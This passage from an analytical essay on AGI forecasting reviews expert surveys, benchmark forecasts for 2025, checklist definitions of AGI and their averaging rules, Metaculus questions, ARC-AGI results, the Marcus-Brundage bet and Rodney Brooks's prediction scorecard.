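Only one of the four tasks that experts expected within six years is clearly done, compared with all four that they expected in seven to ten. Several tasks are in the table because their results were surprising, so these fractions aren't fair estimates for the full list. But the two better tests, the 2023 scores and the 2022 correlation, also indicate that experts were poor at predicting the order in which tasks would be done.

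The forecast for the total number of tasks looks better. Adding the essay, the race and the Putnam to Levermore's ten gives 13. The table omits 15 of the other tasks, such as translation and writing pop songs, and current systems can probably do some of them. So the total is at least roughly the 13 to 19 that respondents expected, and it may be higher.

This is less of a problem for counting milestones than for naming one hard remaining problem. Counting works even if nobody knows which item will be next, as long as early and late surprises roughly cancel, but naming the hard problem requires knowing which item will be last. Anyone who had used this survey to choose the last item in 2016 would have picked theorems, the Putnam or the bestselling novel rather than laundry.

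Surprises reliably cancel out only if they are independent, though, and these weren't. ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the 11 tasks that Alexander counted as done. If OpenAI had released it a year later, and no rival had released something similar first, his total would have been six, and the experts would have looked much too optimistic.

### Forecasts for 2025

More recent forecasts cover shorter periods and have clearer rules for deciding the answer. Around the end of 2024, the group AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, reviewed the results. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The starting scores in the table date from after OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised several of them while the survey was open.

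| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Epoch AI describes the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld as fairly close, but that is partly because they started from known scores. Forecasters expected the SWE-bench Verified score to rise by 16 points, and it rose by nine. They expected the score on Cybench, a test of hacking, to rise by 27 points, and it rose by 47. Epoch AI suspects, based on the reasons forecasters gave, that some didn't extrapolate the existing trend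 and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

Survey respondents also forecast OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge skill. The forecasters mainly underestimated how much a model could help a non-expert with biology.

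The survey's respondents were least accurate on revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct $6.4 billion. Many of them thought revenue would triple in a year at most, which would have raised even the correct figure to only $19.2 billion.

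Revenue grew much faster than the forecasters expected, but they overestimated how much public concern would rise. The median forecaster thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The result was about 0.6%.

### Panels, tournaments and the current year

Skilled forecasters have had trouble with AI too. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, on the forecasting website Metaculus. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, by 0.88 points on the AI questions and 1.25 points on all questions. Alexander describes the advantage on AI questions as about half as big, but it is about 70% as big. He notes that Metaculus may just ask harder questions about AI, so AI may not be harder to forecast in general.

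The Forecasting Research Institute checked its own 2022 tournament three years later. AI experts and superforecasters, the people with the best general forecasting records, had estimated how well AI would do by mid-2025 on three benchmarks and whether it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Across these four questions, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad gold, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Like the tasks that ChatGPT completed, the four results probably share a cause, so they shouldn't be counted as four independent forecasting failures.

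In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long a human expert takes. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, near the end of the survey, the testing organisation METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark. Some panellists therefore had information that others didn't, which will complicate any scoring.

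AI Digest has also repeated its survey for 2026. Entries closed on 25 January, and the final scores will be known after the year ends. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to take part and reports how the project's own staff did the year before. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 and Thomas Larsen came 16th. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall, but eighth among the 138 people who had answered before the o3 announcement. Compared with other participants, these forecasters were most wrong about scores they had expected to rise faster.

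Checks on individual people's predictions are less rigorous. The yearly review *2025 in ai predictions* covers whichever predictions its compiler came across. One concerned an AI that could reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines. The review's verdict was that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could "probably pass", which may well be right but is a judgment rather than a test result.

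### What a good score says about AGI

Half of the 2025 forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and their benchmark forecasts were about right. AI Futures Project notes that, naively, this suggests HLMI is on track for 2030. But it also reports that people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it sooner. (Epoch AI found that the first group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.)

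A result can favour one forecaster over another only if they gave it different probabilities. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2060, but both gave the actual FrontierMath score a 40% chance. The score is then no reason to trust either more than before. As Epoch AI points out, someone may expect AGI late because they think benchmarks measure progress towards it poorly, not because they expect low scores.

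The same problem is more extreme in the 2016 survey, whose dates for HLMI and full automation of labour were 77 years apart. We can't use Levermore's score for the task forecasts to decide which date to believe.

Levermore also looked for evidence on whether good short-term forecasters are good long-term forecasters, and found none either way. He thought the 2016 results should make a sceptic only slightly more inclined to trust the experts' longer-term forecasts.

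Even a perfect forecasting record would apply only to the kinds of task on the list. None of the 32 tasks involves getting better at a job over six months, as a new bookkeeper does. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose problems are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. A forecaster can predict the RE-Bench score exactly and still not know when AI will be able to do that research.

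In 2025, forecasters who were roughly right about the benchmarks expected only about half of the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. This gap between tests and the world therefore does not necessarily make AGI later than the scores suggest.

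## Checklists and scores for how much of AGI is done

To estimate how much of AGI is left, a forecaster needs a list whose items add up to AGI. The 32 tasks in the 2016 survey were not meant to do that, but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to write such a list in *A Definition of AGI*. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models.

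"A Definition of AGI" describes AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult's thinking. Its checklist is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. The checklist has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points.

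| Ability | Example of a test item | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
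| Long-term memory storage | Repeat an address someone mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts on other questions | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |

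GPT-4 gets 27 points out of 100 and GPT-5 gets 57 (58 in the first version of the paper). Each ability is made up of smaller ones that are scored separately. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 gets full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know. It gets half marks for spotting patterns and none for adaptation, which psychologists test with a card game where the player infers the sorting rule from feedback on each move.

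Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but provide no official test set. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders could reach different totals.

Both models score zero on storing new memories. The test items would be trivial for a colleague, such as formatting a balance sheet to a standard the team discussed earlier in the week. A model can do this while the discussion is still in its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength used to compensate for a weakness, and say it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone who cares only about what a system can get done might still give it credit for the tasks where the workaround succeeds.

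Each ability has a maximum of 10 points. GPT-5 already scored all 10 in mathematics, so a model that proved the Riemann Hypothesis would score no higher there.

In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the project still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, with none for 2026 models. In early 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5 when running inside agent software, especially on memory, but he strongly doubted that it would reach 100%. He also guessed that 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test.

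People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can infer a lot about someone from a few short tests. AI systems follow this pattern much less closely. GPT-5, for example, scored ten in mathematics and zero in memory. A full score would therefore be weaker evidence about a machine's untested abilities than about a person's, which is a good reason to share the second doubt.

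### From missing points to a date

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that pace, a model would reach 95 points around September 2028 and 100 in early 2029.

The trouble with this sum is that the 30 points were gained unevenly across abilities. Ten came from vision and hearing, which the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues graded lacked entirely. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed gained nothing, and those three abilities account for more than half of the points still missing (23 of 43).

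Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, looked at the gaps one by one instead. Adam Khoja was one of the paper's authors, and he and Laura Hiscott sort advances in AI into three sizes:

- Business as usual, meaning incremental research and engineering.
- A standard breakthrough, about as big as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024.
- A paradigm shift, on the scale of the pre-trained transformer.

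Khoja and Hiscott think nearly every gap needs only business as usual. On part of a spatial reasoning benchmark, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, compared with 88.9% for the average person. On a visual IQ test, the best models do 15 to 40 points better when they get the puzzles as text instead of pictures, so their weakness is probably in seeing rather than reasoning. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of hallucination, but Anthropic's models did so far less often, which suggests that the problem is tractable. For sound, they suspect that the big companies haven't tried very hard, since the start-up Sesame AI had better voice models than any of them.

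Khoja and Hiscott's case is weakest on intuitive physics. When researchers at Meta showed models videos and asked whether the events were physically plausible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Scores show no upward trend to extrapolate. Khoja and Hiscott argue that general progress tends to raise most scores, so big gains from ordinary engineering wouldn't surprise them. This is the usual argument for milestone counting and it may be right, but it isn't evidence about physics in particular. LeCun thinks this ability may need a more fundamental advance.

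They think only memory storage, which they treat as the same problem as continual learning, needs a standard breakthrough. They doubt it needs a paradigm shift, partly because leading companies are now working on it and say they have ideas close to existing methods.

Khoja's own forecast is a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, that a company will have publicly released a model scoring above 95%. The threshold is well chosen because a model that can't store memories can't score above 90%. His median is only a few months later than the date from the simple trend, although he used a different method.

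OpenAI had released its first reasoning model 13 months before he wrote. Based on that interval, the version of Lindy's Law that fits Alexander's figures would give a 74% chance of another breakthrough of that size by the end of 2028, and 82% by the end of 2030. But the next breakthrough might not be in memory, and ordinary engineering also has to close all the other gaps. By this crude check, 50% by 2028 is plausible and 80% by 2030 looks rather high.

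### Why the averaging rule matters

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score could mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it, so they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes changing how the scores are combined, because adding them up lets great strength in one ability make up for complete failure in another. Other kinds of average allow less of this. If a system has only two abilities, one at 100% and one at 25%, the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 62.5%. The geometric mean (multiply the two scores and take the square root) is 50%. The harmonic mean (average the reciprocals, then take the reciprocal of the result) is 40%. The strictest rule takes the lowest score, 25%.

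All four belong to one family. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores, as fractions of 1, then

M(p) = ((*s*₁^p + *s*₂^p + … + *s*₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

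If any one of the ten scores is zero, the geometric and harmonic means are zero too. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with one in a million, which he describes as small enough not to affect the scores. The change barely affects the score for any one ability, but it affects the average a lot.

In the clearest case, a system scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on one, so its arithmetic mean is 90% and its strict geometric mean is 0%. Fourati's floor of one in a million raises the geometric mean to about 25%, the tenth root of the floor. A floor of one in a thousand, also a negligible level of ability, raises it to about 50%. The table adds the same calculations for GPT-5, using the ten scores from the first version of the paper.

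| Averaging rule | GPT-5 | Nine abilities at 100%, one at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58% | 90% |
| Geometric mean, floor of one in a thousand | 31% | 50% |
| Geometric mean, floor of one in a million | 16% | 25% |
| Geometric mean, no floor | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure, floor of one in a thousand | 29% | not calculated |
| Fourati's measure, floor of one in a million | 24% | 38% |

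(Fourati's text says that GPT-5's geometric mean is near zero, but 16%, the figure in the paper's own results table, is correct for that floor.)

If a model can't store memories at all, its geometric mean depends mostly on the floor, a number that someone chose for convenience. Averaging over many values of p reduces the problem, since changing the floor then moves Fourati's score for GPT-5 by only five points. But the range for p is also a matter of judgement.

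Fourati also considers a hypothetical model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage instead of zero. This change would raise the arithmetic mean from 58% to 61% and Fourati's measure from 24% to about 55%. Even memory storage at 1% of human level would raise the geometric mean from 16% to 39%.

This affects any forecast that extrapolates the score. The arithmetic mean barely rises with the one advance that Khoja and Hiscott think AGI still needs. Fourati's measure rises sharply, but a forecaster who saw a score of 24% the year before couldn't have known from it how close the jump was. The stricter measure makes a bottleneck visible, but a low score doesn't mean that the bottleneck will take long to remove.

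I also doubt that strictness across all ten abilities is right in principle. A blind lawyer would score zero for visual processing, and therefore zero overall under the minimum or the strict geometric mean, but we wouldn't say she lacks general intelligence. The problem gets worse if we apply the geometric mean within each ability, as Fourati does in an appendix. GPT-5's score for auditory processing then falls from 60% to almost zero, partly because it can't judge music, which many capable adults can't do either. Losing long-term memory is much more disabling than being unable to judge music. An averaging formula can't tell us which zeros matter, because that depends on what the abilities are for.

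Fourati defends the measure by noting that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance. Forecasters on Metaculus now expect the best ARC-AGI-2 score to reach 96.5% before 2027, but that score wouldn't show that anyone had solved memory.

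### Two checklists on Metaculus

Another option is to do without averages and require one system to pass every item on a list. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put a question of this kind to users of Metaculus in January 2020, and about 1,800 people have since given a date. The full conditions appear in an early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A typical college-educated person is supposed to find all four easy:

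- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots.
- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, the puzzles about what "it" refers to.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

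It also has to be a single system, not four specialised programs joined together. For instance, it should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game.

These conditions made sense in 2020 but fit current models badly. The Loebner contest has apparently not taken place since 2019, although the question requires only a test of that type, which anyone could organise. The limit on SAT exams is more awkward. A model that has learned from much of the internet has probably seen far more than ten, so a system could solve research-level mathematics and still break this rule. And no company has much to gain from proving that its best model can play a game from 1984. A trader on the betting site Manifold gave that game and the single-system rule as reasons to bet against a positive answer in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*

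Old tests, or tests that nobody has run, can delay the question's resolution, but there are two safeguards. First, a confident, credible statement from the developers is enough, without a public demonstration. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts vote. Second, the answer is backdated to when somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities. If a tester in 2028 showed that a 2026 model met all four conditions, the official date might be either year, depending on how much of the model's capabilities the developers had described in 2026.

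A second Metaculus question, about the "first general AI system", has a harder list of conditions. According to the copy in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send it images and audio and try to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a detailed model car from instructions, average 90% on MMLU with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Language models are already close to the MMLU mark or past it. Assembling the car requires a robot, which most of the definitions of AGI discussed so far don't.

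The Metaculus medians for both questions moved later in 2025. In July 2025, the median for weakly general AI was 2 May 2027. It had moved to October 2027 by the end of October 2025 and to 23 June 2028 by June 2026, so the wait grew from 21 months to 24 in eleven months. The median for the first general AI moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 in October 2025, then back to February 2033 in June 2026.

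By late October 2026, both Metaculus forecasts had moved much earlier, to 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, probably in part because of GPT-6 Astra's release in September. They moved this much even though the questions' conditions never changed. An earlier shift had proved too optimistic. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020.

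Metaculus also gives the range that contains the middle half of the probability. For weakly general AI, that range began on 23 September 2026, about a month before the forecast was made. Forecasters therefore gave a 25% chance that a system meeting all four conditions was already public, though some of that probability may come from old forecasts that people never updated. The remaining wait may be partly for AI to improve and partly for someone to document that a system meets the conditions.

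Passing the second list might not settle whether a system is AGI either. Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the market's creator not being comfortable using the term AGI for the first system that passes.

### A countdown that has reached 98%

The consultant Alan Thompson keeps a much less formal tally, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (2026). He defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of a median human, including at physical tasks such as making coffee in a strange kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture. He raises a single percentage when an announcement impresses him. It stood at 94% in July 2025, 96% that November, 97% in January 2026 and 98% that July.

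At four points a year, the last two points would take six months. But Thompson doesn't publish a rule for how much progress counts as a point. Between January and June 2026, he filed six robotics announcements under 97%. He then raised the score to 98% for a Google DeepMind model that controls a whole humanoid robot. The model screwed in a light bulb only 36% of the time, which Thompson considers too unreliable for the furniture test.

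In his notes, he also treats learning after deployment as unfinished. In April 2026 he described one new method for it as a stepping stone, not the breakthrough he was waiting for. The missing ability can therefore be worth at most two points on his scale, and it shares those with the furniture task. Hendrycks and colleagues give it ten points, and under a strict geometric mean its absence would reduce the whole score to zero. The three methods could give the same machine very different scores.

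This makes Thompson's countdown a poor basis for predicting when AGI will arrive, but it is a useful record of what one attentive person found impressive and when.

### The claim that AGI is already here

In March 2026, Mark Gubrud, who used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, said that he had invented the term and that "we have achieved AGI". Jensen Huang said much the same about achieving AGI a day later, months before GPT-6 Astra came out. In May, Ali Ghodsi of the software company Databricks said he thought we already had AGI. Thompson quotes all three, and none of the quotations includes a test that a system could fail.

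Todd disagreed, arguing that AI in early 2026 met none of four prominent definitions of AGI. One is the ten-ability score. Google DeepMind's definition requires "competent AGI" to match the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and judging its own confidence. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Todd takes this to mean that you would rather hire the AI for almost any job.

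Todd's evidence was a list of things at which AI was still worse than almost everyone, and parts of it soon looked out of date. He wrote that AI couldn't pilot a drone. By July, according to Thompson, Claude Fable 5 had beaten a baseline set by people working with AI on four of the five parts of a drone-flying benchmark. Todd also wrote that AI couldn't manage anything lasting more than a couple of days. That claim is harder to defend after Mollick's 182-page paper, though the paper was a single assignment and not a job. The list also included learning from more experience than fits in the context window, which was still an open problem in October.

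| What the definition requires | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Being able to do many kinds of task, at any level of skill (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, since the first large language models |
| Meeting the four Metaculus conditions for weakly general AI | Unresolved, though forecasters thought it might already be true |
| Matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer (Mollick) | "Almost", in his view |
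| Matching a well-educated adult on ten abilities | Not with GPT-5 |
| Matching the median skilled adult at non-physical tasks (Google DeepMind) | Not in early 2026, according to Todd |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not in early 2026, according to Todd |
| Matching the median human at everything, including physical work (Thompson) | No |

Current AI clearly meets only the first of these definitions, which sets no minimum level of skill. The others that it comes close to meeting don't require a system to keep learning once it is in use. Two people can therefore agree about everything GPT-6 Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because only one of them thinks general intelligence includes the ability to remember what happened last week.

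One of Todd's readers objected to human-level definitions of AGI in general, because what a person can do depends so much on their tools and time. An expert with mathematical software can do far more than the same expert with a pencil. Todd keeps a high bar because if people decide that AGI has arrived and see that life hasn't changed much, they may stop worrying about systems that could do almost everything a person can. He would rather people forecast narrower events, and gives about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research will arrive before 2029.

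## Obstacles that were turned into tests

The narrower forecasts that Todd prefers also suit sceptics. Someone who thinks AGI depends on an unsolved problem can name a task that no system should be able to do until researchers solve that problem. Several prominent sceptics have named such tasks, and by late 2026 many of their tests had results.

### Chollet's puzzles

The software engineer François Chollet based the ARC-AGI tests on a distinction between skill and intelligence. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with practice data or hand-written rules, as Deep Blue's developers did for chess. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, plus some new experience, into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two people started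 with the same knowledge, and one needed 50 rounds of a game to reach a standard that took the other 5,000, Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

A test of this ability needs tasks that nobody can practise for. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the left grid of every pair into the right one. In one task, every area that a green line fully encloses turns yellow. The solver then gets a new left grid and has to produce the matching right grid with every cell correct. The rules rely only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

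Language models did badly on the ARC-AGI benchmark for years. GPT-3 solved none of the tasks in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024 despite far more training. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Like o1, o3 had been trained to reason at length before answering.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined several rules in one task, or made the rule depend on context. It also left out tasks that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of simple rules. Chollet thought this method had worked for about half of the older tasks. The o3 preview scored 75.7% on the older test and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

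ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests, a player has to explore, work out how the objects behave, guess the goal and plan a route to it. The score depends on how many actions the player used as well as on whether it finished, because Chollet's definition is about efficiency.

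| Version | Human baseline | AI score at or soon after launch | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (November 2019) | Roughly 64–76% for ordinary adults, depending on the task set | About 20% (2020 contest) | 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 60% on average; at least two people solved every task | About 4% | About 85% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | People can solve every game | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

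AI systems took about five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, 11 months to reach about that score on ARC-AGI-2, and just over five months on ARC-AGI-3, if one accepts the higher of its two scores. Someone counting milestones would see a fast acceleration. Some of it comes from increased attention, since the big companies largely ignored the puzzles until Chollet and his co-founder offered a large prize for solving them in 2024. But scores still rose very fast after 2024, even though each version was supposed to be harder for machines than the one before.

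### Why one model got two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It gives the model a description of the game, sends back the model's chosen action, and controls what the model can keep from one request to the next. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses.

With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the visible notes it wrote, so it lost any reasoning behind its last move that wasn't in them. The Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available.

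With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the level of reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with no extra reasoning. The adapter runs also cost less, at $17,332 for the maximum setting compared with $26,098 with the Standard harness. These results suggest that Astra could work out the games, and that it scored lower in the Standard runs mostly because it lacked a reliable record of what it had already worked out.

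The Standard harness gives a fairer ranking of different companies' models because it treats them all alike. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that human players also remember what they just tried, which is a good reason to use the adapter when comparing Astra with people. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that rival developers have no access to the adapter, but ARC Prize has published the code for both approaches and plans to report both scores for future models.

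With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that a machine might solve the games but would need many more actions than a person. The comparison group was roughly 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not picked for their skill at puzzles.

ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize also believes an AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra's 62.7% falls well short of that.

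### Marcus's ten tasks

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus has put money on his doubts. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of that year:

- Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it without inventing anything or giving away spoilers.
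- Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
- Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without hallucinations.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
- Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
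- Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
- Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries that change a field's paradigm.
- Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The last four tasks test the limits of human ability, and three of them (the books, screenplays and discoveries) must be done with little or no human help. Brundage can't win without at least one of those three, because there are only seven other tasks. A reader of the bet complained that these tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

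If AI falls short, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If it succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's. At those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% sure of winning for the bet to be fair to him. (Both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the real stake is who chooses the charity.)

Some of the terms avoid problems that spoiled earlier tests. A task counts if it is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no company has tried it. Ten separate programs don't qualify, although developers may adapt a system somewhat for each task. A panel of judges will decide, and they can take months if they need to. After a mathematician objected to the phrase "arbitrary proofs", the two men narrowed the last task to 20 papers from different areas, and the system must convert all of them correctly.

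Marcus is ahead so far. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. jessicata, the blogger who compiles the yearly review of AI predictions, judged that he was right and that AI could perhaps do the reading task. A commenter thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do the coding task too. On 6 September 2026, Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten tasks, according to the Spanish-language Diario TI article *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

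He isn't neutral about his own bet, and his count of one or two tasks looks low. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the video game task, and a model that helped write a long machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis may well be able to convert 20 ordinary papers. That proof is probably the closest result yet to the discovery task, but Alpoge worked on it with Claude, and the judges might not think that proving a very old conjecture changes a paradigm. Brundage needs eight tasks, so he is far short even on a generous count.

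Marcus's terms were once much easier for AI to meet. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Musk a bet on whether AI could do three of five tasks in 2029. Marcus's later bet with Brundage includes four of the five (the film, the novel, the code and the proofs). It leaves out cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. In a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters collectively gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning the newer bet. Forecasters on a related question gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030.

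Those forecasters therefore expected Marcus to win one bet and AI to meet the other standard about two years later. The extra time explains part of the difference, but much of it comes from the tasks involving the Pulitzer, the Oscar and the Nobel. Anyone who cites the result in 2028 as evidence about AGI should say which of the ten tasks decided it.

### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every year until 2050. They cover self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. In the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, he grades seven more before their dates have arrived. He counts six as correct and one, that regular suborbital tourist flights would begin by 2026, as too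 optimistic. That leaves 19 undecided, including five things he doesn't expect before 2050.

The table gives six of the predictions that bear on AI, with his latest verdicts.

| Prediction in 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Correct, called early |
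| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Correct, called early |
| A robot that delivers parcels inside the front door | Demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | Correct; no plausible demonstration yet |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context | Demonstration not before 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration not before 2026, product not before 2030 | No demonstration yet |

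Most of these are claims that something will not happen before a given year, so they are correct whether it happens later or never. Brooks's record therefore shows that promoters in 2018 were far too hopeful about robots, but it gives little support to any particular date. Brooks concludes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he was a little too optimistic overall.

He judges his prediction about the "next big thing" generously. Language models are a form of deep learning, so it's doubtful that they count as something beyond it. He admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models, and in early 2023 he thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic rules. He was right that the key research paper already existed, since the paper that introduced the transformer had appeared in 2017.

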